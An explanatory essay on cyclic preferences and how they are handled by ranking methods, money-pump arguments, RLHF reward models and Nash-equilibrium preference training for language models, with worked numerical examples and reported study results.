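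The condition about copies matters in Ana's case. Suppose her list contains four concert tickets that she considers equally good, instead of one. Her tastes are the same, but the least-squares scores become 1/6 for the laptop, 0 for each concert and −1/6 for the holiday, which is the opposite of the original order. Minimum reversal now also puts the laptop first and the holiday last. Keeping the holiday above the laptop would require reversing at least one preference for each of the four concerts, for a total of 4, while putting the laptop above the holiday requires reversals totalling only 3. The maximal lottery still gives the holiday and the laptop 1/5 each, and the concerts share the remaining 3/5. An analyst who uses scores or rankings on cyclic preferences therefore has to decide what counts as a separate item, and that decision can change which item wins.

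### A neural network trained on circular choices

An informal experiment shows what happens when someone fits one number per item without checking for cycles. The experimenter took a list of items with a known order, generated pairwise choices from it, and trained a small neural network to give each item a score. The training penalised the network for each choice by

log(1 + exp(score of rejected item − score of chosen item))

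which is the Bradley-Terry model's penalty for predicting that choice poorly.

With consistent choices, the network recovered the order of the items after about 20,000 training steps, and its scores rose from item to item in roughly equal increments. It still recovered the order when the experimenter made 10% of the choices random. When the choices contained a loop, the scores still rose in roughly equal increments outside the loop but bunched together near it.

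The test with random choices was easy because the errors favoured no item and affected all pairs alike, so they mostly cancelled out. We also learn little about value from the even spacing, because perfectly consistent choices show only the order of the items.

The experimenter suggested that the bunching might be useful, since items that people confuse are probably close in value. That is plausible when people choose inconsistently between two items, but it doesn't follow for a cycle, where strong preferences can also produce equal scores, as in Ana's second table.

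Readers disagreed about what the network should have computed. One pointed out that the Hodge decomposition gives a unique set of scores by direct calculation, without a network. Another wanted the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices, and noted that finding it is NP-hard. The experimenter wondered how a problem could be both hard and directly solvable, but the two readers were describing different problems, as Ana's example shows.

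Suppose someone prefers vanilla to chocolate, chocolate to mint and mint to vanilla. The Hodge method treats all three flavours as equal, which discards all three preferences. The other method reverses one preference and keeps two, but if the preferences are equally strong, it has to choose which one to reverse arbitrarily.

Unlike a table of scores, the network can score new items that resemble old ones. Another reader questioned whether anyone should fit a utility function to highly inconsistent preferences.

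### The money pump

The best-known argument for removing cycles is that they leave a person open to exploitation. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book that defends expected utility theory in this way, begins with an academic in 1955 who is choosing between three jobs:

- full professor at $5,000;
- associate professor at $5,500;
- assistant professor at $6,000.

The academic prefers full professor to associate and associate to assistant, because the extra prestige is worth a slightly lower salary. But they prefer assistant to full, because the salary gap between those two is too large. They start with an offer of the full professorship, and a corrupt dean proposes three trades.

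1. They pay $20 to switch to assistant professor.
2. They pay $20 to switch to associate professor.
3. They pay $20 to switch back to full professor.

They now have the job they started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades. They preferred each trade, so according to the argument, their preferences are to blame.

Someone who knows which trades are coming can avoid this. They know they would accept the third trade, so accepting the second would leave them as a full professor with less money. They prefer being an assistant professor to that, so they refuse the second trade. They pay $20 once, for a job they prefer to the one they had.

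But foresight doesn't protect them from every sequence of offers. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, described a pump that works on people who plan ahead, by having the exploiter repeat offers that they refuse. It assumes that they would trust themselves to choose rationally even after an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid that assumption. *Money-Pump Arguments* sets out a pump of this kind, in which accepting any offer ends the bargaining:

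1. Pay a little and keep the full professorship.
2. If you refuse, you may switch to associate professor.
3. If you refuse again, you may switch to assistant professor.

Anyone who refuses every offer keeps the full professorship for free. But the academic would accept the third offer, since they prefer assistant to full. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between associate and assistant, and they take associate. That makes the first offer in effect a choice between paying to stay a full professor and becoming an associate professor, and they prefer to pay if the price is small enough.

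One reply is that the academic could decide at the start to refuse all three offers and stick to that plan. Rabinowicz agrees that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness. A defender of cyclic preferences needs only the weaker claim that rationality permits it. *Money-Pump Arguments* rejects that claim too. When the third offer comes, the academic prefers the assistant professorship, and nothing they still care about gives them a reason to refuse it. They could escape the pump by changing their preferences so that they no longer want the post, but then their preferences would no longer be cyclic.

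This objection assumes that only the options still available should influence a choice. Someone who thinks keeping to a sensible plan is itself a reason to act will reject that assumption, so the dispute is partly about planning.

Another reply is that an option's value can depend on the alternatives. In an example from *Money-Pump Arguments*, a person prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering. But they prefer mountaineering to staying at home when those are the only options, because staying would then be cowardly. The cycle disappears if we treat staying at home as two outcomes, one cowardly and one not. A utility function can then represent the preferences, but it gives staying at home two values, one for each outcome.

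Treating outcomes with different histories as different outcomes can also block the money pump. The academic might prefer being an associate professor to "being a full professor after paying for what was free". A forum discussion, *a confusion about preference orderings*, lists among the argument's substantive assumptions that past trades don't affect present preferences. But if any difference in history can make an outcome new, no set of choices could count as cyclic. *Money-Pump Arguments* therefore separates outcomes only when it is rational to care about the difference, and argues that a lost chance to keep something for free is a sunk cost. Caring about cowardice is easier to defend as rational, but people who disagree about what is worth caring about will also disagree about which preferences are really cyclic.

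Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic money pump argument covers only cycles of strict preference, so it doesn't apply to someone who is indifferent between A and B and between B and C but prefers A to C. The argument also doesn't show which preference in a cycle is mistaken. So even if Ana accepts that she should give up her cycle, it gives her no reason to choose the least-squares order over either minimum-reversal ranking.

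### Cycles that people have reasons for

Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) report that most theorists consider it irrational to violate transitivity. Fishburn was the best-known exception. His *Nontransitive Preferences in Decision Theory* (1991) contrasts researchers who blame cycles on careless choices or faulty experiments with those who think cycles can result from careful comparison. Elsewhere, he argues that reasonable people sometimes have cyclic preferences that reflect their true feelings, and that the aversion to such preferences is unjustified.

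One of Fishburn's examples comes from a 1954 study in which Kenneth May asked 62 college students to compare three imaginary marriage partners.

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| Y | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| Z | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

Suppose that, of three potential partners, X beats Y on intelligence and wealth, Y beats Z on intelligence and looks, and Z beats X on looks and wealth. Anyone who prefers the partner with more advantages in each pair has a preference cycle, although each preference has a clear reason.

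In *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, Baumann (2022) gives a case that depends on the size of price differences. Fred can buy pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 or saltimbocca for $6. He hardly cares about a $2 difference in price, but he does care about a $4 difference.

| Fred's preference | Taste | Money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti over pizza | +0.3 | −0.001 | 0.299 |
| Saltimbocca over spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | 0.299 |
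| Pizza over saltimbocca | −0.6 | +0.799 | 0.199 |

Baumann argues that Fred isn't irrational, because no available choice would be better for him, and that calling him irrational just for violating transitivity assumes what is in dispute. But Baumann thinks transitivity is still a rational requirement for people who care about only one thing, such as the taste of fruit, and for people who weigh each difference in proportion to its size.

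A critic can reply that Fred's two small steps cost him $4 in total, so he should count them as $4. Minimum reversal drops his weakest preference, for pizza over saltimbocca, and so recommends the expensive meal, although the $4 difference is the one that matters to him. This is consistent with the opposite correction, which is to give the $4 less weight. We can't tell from the numbers alone whether he underrates $2 or overrates $4.

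### Asking the person

An analyst can also show people their cycles and let them decide what to do about them. If Ana says one choice was a mistake, the analyst should reverse that preference; if she doesn't really care which item she gets, give the items equal scores; and if the options differ in a way the list left out, describe them more fully. If she stands by all three preferences, the analyst can keep the pairwise strengths and ask her which item she wants from the set on offer.

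Some people will want to revise their choices when they learn that their preferences form a cycle. The statistician Leonard Savage wrote that finding a cycle in his own preferences made him as uncomfortable as finding a contradiction in his beliefs. But a revised choice isn't necessarily a more accurate measure of what someone prefers. How researchers display options affects how often people's choices are transitive, so how an analyst presents a cycle could influence how someone resolves it. People may also change an answer only to look consistent.

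Nobody could review every possible loop in a long list, since 100 items contain 161,700 sets of three. The Hodge decomposition can help an analyst find the largest inconsistencies, and many of those won't affect the decision. If Ana's only cycle is among items she would never choose, the analyst doesn't need to ask her about it.

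## What does learning from human feedback assume about people?

AI developers who train on human feedback also start from a list of pairwise choices, but they need values for items that nobody has compared. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure, known as RLHF:

1. Developers train a language model to imitate good answers.
2. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a network that gives every response a score.
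3. Developers adjust the language model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they had after step 1.

In one example, a person asked who the president of South Africa was. One AI system answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer.

### One score per response

Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The reward model assumes that the chance of a rater choosing y over y′ is

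P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y′) − r(x, y)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, with r as the logarithm of the positive score s. Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most likely, which means minimising the sum, over all comparisons, of

log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

The small network trained on circular choices used the same penalty. The penalty is 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

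Like that small network, a reward model can score new items because it computes each score from features of the text. It turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers (4,096 for a model such as LLaMA 7B), and the score is a weighted sum of that list. Training on one comparison therefore also changes the scores of other responses with similar features.

As with Ana's items, only differences between scores matter, so a response that scores 5 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than one that scores 3 on another. This isn't a problem in step 3, where the language model only has to choose between responses to the same prompt.

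The whole procedure makes five assumptions about people:

- One number can represent how good a response is.
- Preferences are transitive, which follows from having one number per response.
- Choice noise depends only on the difference between two scores.
- Raters are interchangeable, so it doesn't matter who made which comparison.
- A random mixture of responses is worth the average of their scores, as in expected utility theory.

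### How consistent are raters?

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared responses that used an AI system's memory differently. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

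If a rater favours one response with probability p, and her two answers are independent, she agrees with herself with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 68% then corresponds to a p of 80%, 74% to 85%, and 59% to 71%. Bradley-Terry predicts roughly this pattern, since a larger difference in score should make choices more consistent. But with so few comparisons, the gap between 74% and 59% could be due to chance, and some raters may have changed their minds rather than made mistakes.

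Choices can also depend on things other than the difference in value. As with Tversky and Russo's rectangles, responses with a similar structure may be easier to compare. Some errors also consistently favor one kind of response. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports that people prefer longer responses even when quality is the same. Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove this bias. The reward model scores longer responses higher, and step 3 then makes the language model's responses longer.

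### Raters who want different things

Developers often pool comparisons without knowing who made them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that the pooled choices may not follow a Bradley-Terry model even if each rater's choices do.

| Response | Score for type A | Score for type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
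| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Response 1 wins 57% of the pooled choices against response 3, and response 2 wins 52% against it. From these figures, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that response 1 beats response 2 about 55% of the time, but response 1 actually wins slightly less than half.

With enough data, a single set of scores ranks responses by how often they win against the alternatives in the dataset, which is a version of the Borda score. If all three responses are equally common, response 1 comes first, although response 2 has the highest average. Even with unlimited data, the order also depends on which alternatives the developers included. If responses 1 and 2 are equally common, response 1 replaces response 2 in first place when the share of response 3 rises from 2% to 4%.

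Pooling can also favour a response that nobody likes much. Suppose a third of raters strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. With the scores Shirali and colleagues use, medium summaries have the lowest average score but come first because they win 50.3% of comparisons against each of the other two lengths.

They found a similar problem in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They estimated scores for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, then ranked the four possible answers. The Borda order put the third answer first, although it was no group's favourite. The weighted average put "not at all likely" first. A moderate change in how often each answer appeared as an alternative also changed the Borda winner.

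Developers can't fix this by estimating the average preference from the same data. Suppose one third of raters prefer response X to response Y by 4 points, and the rest prefer Y by 1.05 points. Their pooled choices split 50–50, just as they would if everyone were indifferent, even though raters prefer X by 0.63 points on average. Shirali and colleagues show that nobody can learn the average from anonymous comparisons. Developers can improve the estimate if they know that the same person made two of the comparisons.

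Step 3 can then make the model produce the majority's choice almost every time, even when the majority is modest. If 60% of raters prefer X to Y, X's score is 0.41 higher than Y's. Suppose the original language model produced X and Y equally often. With a penalty weight of 1 for moving away from that model, the trained model produces X 60% of the time. With a weight of 0.1, it produces X 98% of the time, so the 40% of raters who prefer Y hardly ever get it.

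### Why pairwise choices can't identify types of rater

Pairwise choices may not be enough for a developer to discover the types of rater and train a separate reward model for each. An example with two invented groups shows why.

| Group | Half of the raters | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| First | A over B over C | C over B over A |
| Second | A over C over B | B over C over A |

In both groups, raters split 50–50 on every pair. No number of anonymous comparisons could distinguish the groups, although B is the compromise in the first and C in the second.

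Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis analysed this problem in 2025. According to the summary in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), they argue that pairwise labels can mix the preferences of different groups in ways that nobody can separate without additional structure or richer feedback. Raheja and Pochhi describe the result as requiring rankings of at least three responses. Such rankings would separate the two groups in this example, because nobody in the first puts B at the top and nobody in the second puts C there. Linking two choices by the same rater would also be enough here, because everyone in the first group who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, while nobody in the second group has both preferences.

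A 50–50 split could also come from raters who have no preference but must pick something. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that no estimation method can distinguish this from real disagreement using only anonymous forced choices. Asking the same people again would help, because those with firm views would repeat their answers, while those picking at random would repeat them only half the time. Allowing raters to answer "neither" would also help, though some might use it for a tie and others for responses they can't compare.

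### Majorities that form a cycle

As the three rotating orders showed, raters whose own preferences are transitive can still produce majority preferences that form a cycle, called a Condorcet cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) state the consequence for reward models in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. When there are at least three responses and raters don't split exactly 50–50 on any pair, a reward model can score the majority-preferred response in every pair above the other if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle.

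The proof is the same as for a single person's utility function, with majority preferences in place of personal ones. The theorem requires only that the scores rank the options correctly, not that they predict how often each is chosen, so replacing the Bradley-Terry formula with another way of turning scores into choices would not help.

To estimate how common these cycles are, Liu, Long and colleagues assume that each rater ranks all the responses with no ties or cycles. With three responses, about 6% of the possible ways of dividing raters among the six rankings produce a cycle. This figure doesn't measure how often cycles occur in real groups of people.

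The probability of a cycle grows quickly with the number of responses to a prompt. If three raters each rank the responses at random, any given three responses have a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle. Thirty responses contain ten separate groups of three, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or 44%. The same calculation gives at least 85% for 99 responses and 99.7% for 300. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that with three or more raters who rank at random, the chance of having no cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of responses grows.

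The paper proves a similar result for raters who don't rank responses uniformly at random. In this version, every response has a positive weight within fixed limits. Each rater picks a top response with probability proportional to its weight, then picks the next from those left in the same way, and so on. The paper concludes that RLHF will fail to represent human preferences effectively.

That conclusion is too strong for this kind of rater. Under these rules, the chance that a rater puts response i above response j is i's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. With enough raters, the majorities would almost always follow the weights and there would be no cycle, unless some weights were equal. The cycles in the theorem arise because the number of raters stays fixed while the number of responses grows, so a small panel produces some majorities by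 chance. A reward model that left out these cycles would describe the wider population correctly. It would be wrong if the population itself had a Condorcet cycle, as when three equally large groups rank three responses ABC, BCA and CAB.

### How often do cycles appear in feedback?

The question needs separate answers for human raters and AI judges, because developers now use language models to make many of the comparisons. For human raters, the large datasets provide little evidence of whether preferences are transitive. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) assembled 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers to questions, but they counted cycles only in the judgements of AI systems. Many of the human comparisons could not have revealed a cycle. They come from sites such as Reddit, and a later comment counts as preferred to an earlier one if readers gave it a higher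 score. Each comment has only one score, so preferences inferred this way are always transitive.

Anyone who measured how often people's choices are circular would have to compare that rate with the rate expected from noise. Suppose a rater with transitive preferences picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, in line with the 68% self-agreement above. Under Bradley-Terry, if the rater judged each of the three pairs once, the choices would be circular 7.5% of the time.

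There are several measurements of intransitivity in AI judges. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models compare pairs of responses to the same instructions. They showed each pair in both orders, twice per order, and averaged the results. For each of four sets of three AI systems, they calculated the share of instructions on which the judge's preferences among the three systems' responses were intransitive.

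Jahan and colleagues asked three AI judges to make each comparison three times and took the majority answer. They counted a violation when A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) varied the order of the responses and counted cases where the judge preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C.

| Source | AI judge | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0% to 8.5% |
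| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9% to 22.9% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | 7.6% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 10.8% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout | 12.2% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% |

These rates aren't directly comparable. A judge that picked at random would produce cycles in 25% of triples, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance. But Jahan and colleagues call a triple untestable when one answer wins its first two comparisons, because the third comparison can't complete a cycle. If they left such triples out of the total, a random judge's cycle rate on their measure could be as high as 50%.

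None of the studies fully rules out noise. Most of GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycles probably come from position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears. On more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order of the responses reversed at least one of its three preferences. GPT-4-Turbo produced some cycles even where swapping reversed none of its preferences, so position bias can't be the only cause. But it produced cycles most often when the three systems were about equally good, and a slight lean towards one of two similar responses may not reflect a preference.

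Jahan and colleagues took the majority of three judgments, which removes much of the random variation but not position bias. In a separate test, they swapped the order of the answers being compared and measured how well the judges matched human preferences. Accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points for Gemini and Llama, the two judges with more cycles, and hardly changed for GPT-4o.

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 68% for Qwen2.5-Max, but this is the share of responses that belong to a loop of any length, and some links in a loop can be ties. If a judge ranks seven responses perfectly, except that it prefers the last to the first, all seven are part of a loop. This measure then gives 100%, although only five of the 35 possible triples are cycles.

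Stronger judges are now available than the ones in these studies. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared 20 models and found that more capable ones had fewer cycles in their choices, with a correlation of −0.67. Leaving out models with strong position bias weakened the correlation to −0.60.

### When outcomes are uncertain

Step 3 maximises the average score of the language model's responses, which treats scores as utilities in the von Neumann–Morgenstern sense. Raters usually provide no evidence that scores are such utilities, because they compare two fixed texts rather than two lotteries.

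Suppose raters pick B over A 73% of the time and C over B 88% of the time. The Bradley-Terry scores are then about 0 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C, so an even mixture of A and C averages 1.5 and scores higher than always giving B. But raters may choose C over B so consistently because the two are easy to compare, rather than because C is much better. They may also dislike the risk of getting A. The comparisons don't show whether raters would prefer the mixture to B.

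Risk is harder to ignore in robotics, where the same action can lead to different results. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot moving among pedestrians. The robot could take seven actions, such as stopping or turning left, and they ran each one 50 times in every scene. They scored the results on five features, including progress towards the goal and number of collisions.

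Simulated users then compared pairs of actions. Some followed expected utility, and others followed cumulative prospect theory, in which people give extra weight to losses and to small probabilities. With the standard settings from Tversky and Kahneman, a 2% chance of a loss such as a collision counts as about 8%, and losses count 2.25 times as much as equal gains. In a more extreme version, the 2% chance counts as 14%, and losses count 3 times as much as equal gains.

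Tung and colleagues trained two learners on these choices, both using the Bradley-Terry formula. One assumed expected utility, and the other estimated the users' risk parameters along with the value of each feature. They measured regret, which is how much worse the learner's chosen action was than the user's own choice in new scenes.

The simpler learner had the lowest regret when users followed expected utility, because the risk-aware learner had unnecessary parameters to estimate. When users followed prospect theory, the risk-aware learner's regret fell steadily as it received more comparisons, while the simpler learner's stayed higher. The simpler learner can account for a user's caution only by exaggerating how bad collisions are. That may fit choices involving a 2% risk, but the same user treats a 50% risk as about 46%, so the exaggeration doesn't fit choices at that level of risk.

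This was a small simulation with no human participants, and the risk-aware learner used the same theory that generated the choices. The learner could do worse if people departed from expected utility in some other way. Low regret also means only that the robot copies the user's attitude to risk, and someone who overweights a 2% chance of collision might, on reflection, prefer a robot that doesn't.

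### The case for a single score

Reward models remain popular partly because they need few comparisons. Giving each response one score takes far fewer numbers than estimating a separate preference strength for every pair, and sharing features across responses reduces that number further. Reward models are also easy to use because the language model needs only one score for each response it produces.

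Models that give each answer a single score often predict people's choices about as well as more flexible methods. Jahan and colleagues rated each answer on nine qualities, such as coherence and completeness, and fitted a logistic regression to the differences between answers. This is a Bradley-Terry model in which an answer's score is a weighted sum of its ratings. It matched 68% of human preferences, while GPT-4o, which saw both answers together and could produce cycles, matched 69%. Other methods may not be able to do much better, since people in a different study agreed with their own earlier choices only 68% of the time.

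A Bradley-Terry fit can help even when the judgements contain cycles. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among their 20 AI systems once they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions. They then fitted Bradley-Terry scores to comparisons between every pair of systems. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 96.4% with one based on human votes, against 95.0% for the usual method of comparing every system with a single baseline.

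*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) defends the single score as a smooth approximation to preferences that are noisy and partly cyclic. It attributes most cycles to near ties, subjective questions and disagreement between groups of raters. Its developers correct or give less weight to comparisons that form cycles contradicting a reward model based on human judgements. This makes sense for mistakes, but that reward model also gives each response one score, so the procedure would treat a real cycle in people's preferences as a mistake too.

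Removing cycles may not improve predictions much. When Yu and colleagues filtered them out of an AI judge's training data, the share of responses in cycles fell from 64% to 51%, but agreement with human raters rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. If *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* is right that general quality is mostly transitive and cycles come from style, a single score captures the more important part of people's preferences.

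Training on such scores also works in practice. Raheja and Pochhi report that RLHF raised a Llama 3 model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an AI-judged test, from 15% to 28%. They also describe a finding by Gao and colleagues that as training moves the language model further from its starting point, the reward model's scores keep rising, but the true quality of the responses peaks and then declines. A reward model that accurately predicts choices between ordinary responses can still be wrong about the unusual ones that training produces.

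## How can an AI system be trained on preferences without a reward function?

Developers can train a language model to produce responses that people prefer in comparisons, without first giving each response a score. A model's policy is the rule that sets its chance of producing each response to a prompt. The aim is to find a policy whose responses are, at least half the time, preferred over those of any other policy.

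Write P(π over π′) for the chance that a person prefers a response from policy π to one from policy π′. The aim is to find the π with the best worst case:

max over π of (min over π′ of P(π over π′))

Training on preferences can be treated as a game in which two players each choose a policy, π and π′. The first player scores P(π over π′), the probability that a response from π is preferred to one from π′, and the second scores 1 minus that. Subtracting one half from each score makes the game zero-sum. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching policy alone. Because the game is symmetric, both players can use the same equilibrium policy, and no rival policy wins more than half the time against it. Such a policy always exists, because it is a maximal lottery over responses.

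### Cycles and clear winners

Suppose people compare three responses the way Ana compared the holiday, the laptop and the concert. A beats B 95% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and C beats A 73% of the time. The equilibrium policy produces C about half the time and A and B about a quarter of the time each. It wins exactly half its comparisons with each response. A reward model trained equally on all three pairs scores A highest. Training on that reward with a weak penalty for moving away from the original model gives a policy that produces A almost every time, although people usually prefer C to A.

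If one response beats every other and there is no penalty, the equilibrium always produces that response, as any maximal lottery would. In an example from Liu, Long and colleagues, 53% of raters prefer D to A, 52% prefer it to B and 51% prefer it to C, while A, B and C form a cycle. The cycle doesn't affect the equilibrium, which produces D every time, even though nearly half of raters prefer each alternative to D.

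The two kinds of training can also disagree when there is no cycle. In another example from the same paper, five raters rank three responses. Two rank them A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B. C beats each of the others by three votes to two, so the equilibrium always produces C. A reward model scores A highest, because A wins seven of its ten comparisons and C wins six. C isn't obviously the better choice, since two raters put it last and nobody puts A last.

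Even when preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, the policy with the highest average score can differ from the one people prefer more often if the available policies are limited. Suppose three responses score 0, 0.69 and 2.20, and a developer must choose between two policies. One always gives the middle response. The other gives the worst response two thirds of the time and the best one third of the time. The second policy has the higher average score, 0.73, but people prefer the first policy's response 50.5% of the time.

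### Nash learning from human feedback

That example comes from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023), which most later work builds on. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with studying the problem first, earlier that year. Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a pairwise preference model, a network that reads a prompt and two responses and estimates the chance that a random person prefers the first response. They suggest starting from a language model that already answers questions such as "which response do you prefer?" and then training it on human choices.

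With unlimited data, the preference model would learn the share of people who prefer each response in a pair. That share doesn't depend on which other responses the developers included, but a reward model's scores can depend on them.

As in RLHF, a penalty keeps the new policy close to a reference policy μ, usually the model before this stage of training:

P_τ(π over π′) = P(π over π′) − τ × KL(π, μ) + τ × KL(π′, μ)

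KL measures how far a policy has moved from the reference, and τ is the weight of the penalty. Each player loses points for its own distance and gains points for its opponent's. The game now has exactly one equilibrium policy π*, which satisfies

π*(y) is proportional to μ(y) × exp(P(y over π*) / τ)

RLHF's best policy has the same form, with the reward score in place of the win rate. In the earlier example where 60% of raters prefer X to Y, the equilibrium policy produces X 52% of the time when τ is 1, 73% when τ is 0.1, and almost always when τ is 0.01. So a modest majority can nearly eliminate the minority's preferred response here too.

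The algorithm for finding the equilibrium, Nash-MD, repeats three steps:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference, by multiplying π(y)^(1−ητ) by μ(y)^(ητ) and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. Here η is the learning rate.
2. Find each response's win rate against this mixture.
3. Multiply each response's probability in the mixture by exp(η × its win rate), and rescale again.

For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Suppose also that the reference produces A, B and C equally often, η is 1 and τ is 0.5.

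| Response | Current policy | Mixture | Win rate against mixture | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 46% | 50% | 46% |
| B | 20% | 27% | 46% | 26% |
| C | 20% | 27% | 54% | 28% |

C gains more than B because C beats A, the most common response. The equilibrium here gives each response a probability of one third. Munos and colleagues prove that, with a suitably shrinking learning rate, the KL distance to the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T steps.

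The guarantee applies to the latest policy. With many older methods, only the average of all past policies approaches the equilibrium, while the current policy may keep circling it, moving from A to C to B and back. To use that average, a developer would have to store many copies of a large language model.

A language model has too many possible responses to calculate every win rate. In practice, the current model generates one response, and an approximate mixture of the current and reference models generates another. If the preference model gives the first response more than a 50% chance of winning, training makes that response more likely, subject to the penalty.

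### The first experiment

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, varying the weight of the starting model in the opponent's mixture. PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, judged the summaries.

| Weight on the starting model | Wins against an RLHF model |
|---|---|
| 0 (the model plays itself) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
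| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (a fixed opponent) | 14.8% |

The model with a weight of 0.125 beat all 13 others in the comparison. But the researchers say the experiment wasn't meant to show that one approach is better. The RLHF model learned from a reward model and the others from a preference model, and these two models may have differed in quality. The researchers also didn't tune the methods individually.

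The results don't show that cycles matter either. The model trained only against the starting model beat it 94% of the time, while the model with a weight of 0.125 beat the starting model 98% of the time. This suggests that a fixed, weak opponent makes training less effective, which could happen with transitive preferences too. The judge's verdicts do contain a cycle. The self-play model beat the model with a weight of 0.5 (50.1%), which beat the RLHF model (50.1%), which beat the self-play model (51.1%). But these margins are so small that the cycle could easily be noise.

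Later work has mostly looked for better ways to reach the same kind of equilibrium. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a simple form of self-play converges but finds that it may be unstable. Its method, Nash Prox, stabilizes training with a proximal point scheme, which solves a series of easier problems that each limit how far the policy moves.

### General Preference Optimization

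Zhang and colleagues train a policy using their General Preference Model, which gives each response a list of coordinates instead of a score. Their method, General Preference Optimization (GPO), maximises the average strength of preference, measured in log-odds, rather than the win rate. This can change the equilibrium. In the example with win rates of 95%, 73% and 73%, C would make up 60% of the mixture instead of about half.

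In each round, the language model writes several responses to every prompt. GPO scores each response by its average strength against the whole batch and raises the probability of high-scoring responses. Each response therefore gets a single number, but that number changes as the model's other responses change. The researchers prove that the average of the policies from all rounds approaches an equilibrium, but their experiments test each round's policy separately.

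RewardBench tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses. With a 2-billion-parameter network, the General Preference Model scored 82.3% on it and Bradley-Terry scored 74.9%. With an 8-billion-parameter network, the scores were 91.9% and 90.6%. The General Preference Model's scores use the number of coordinates that did best on the benchmark, which slightly favours it.

They then used both kinds of preference model to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, for three rounds. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4-turbo compares a model's responses with its own. The General Preference Model led to more wins than Bradley-Terry but also to much longer responses, which AI judges tend to favour. After AlpacaEval's correction for length, Bradley-Terry did better with both sizes of preference model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that longer answers may cover more of what a prompt asks for.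 In a one-round test with another judge, they adjusted the training for length, and the corrected scores were almost identical, at 45.55% and 45.51%.

### General Preference Reinforcement Learning

In May 2026, Umer and colleagues reported a much larger gain with General Preference Reinforcement Learning (GPRL). It uses the same kind of preference model but keeps the pairs of coordinates separate for longer:

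1. The language model writes eight responses to a prompt.
2. For each pair of coordinates, GPRL calculates every response's average strength against the other seven.
3. It rescales these averages so that every pair of coordinates has the same spread, then adds them up.
4. Training makes responses with high totals more likely.

The rescaling is meant to stop the model from improving its total through one quality alone, such as length. A monitor also tracks how much each pair of coordinates contributes to the differences between responses. If the pattern of contributions moves too far from its starting point, the monitor reduces the weight on any pair whose contribution has grown and strengthens the penalty for diverging from the reference model.

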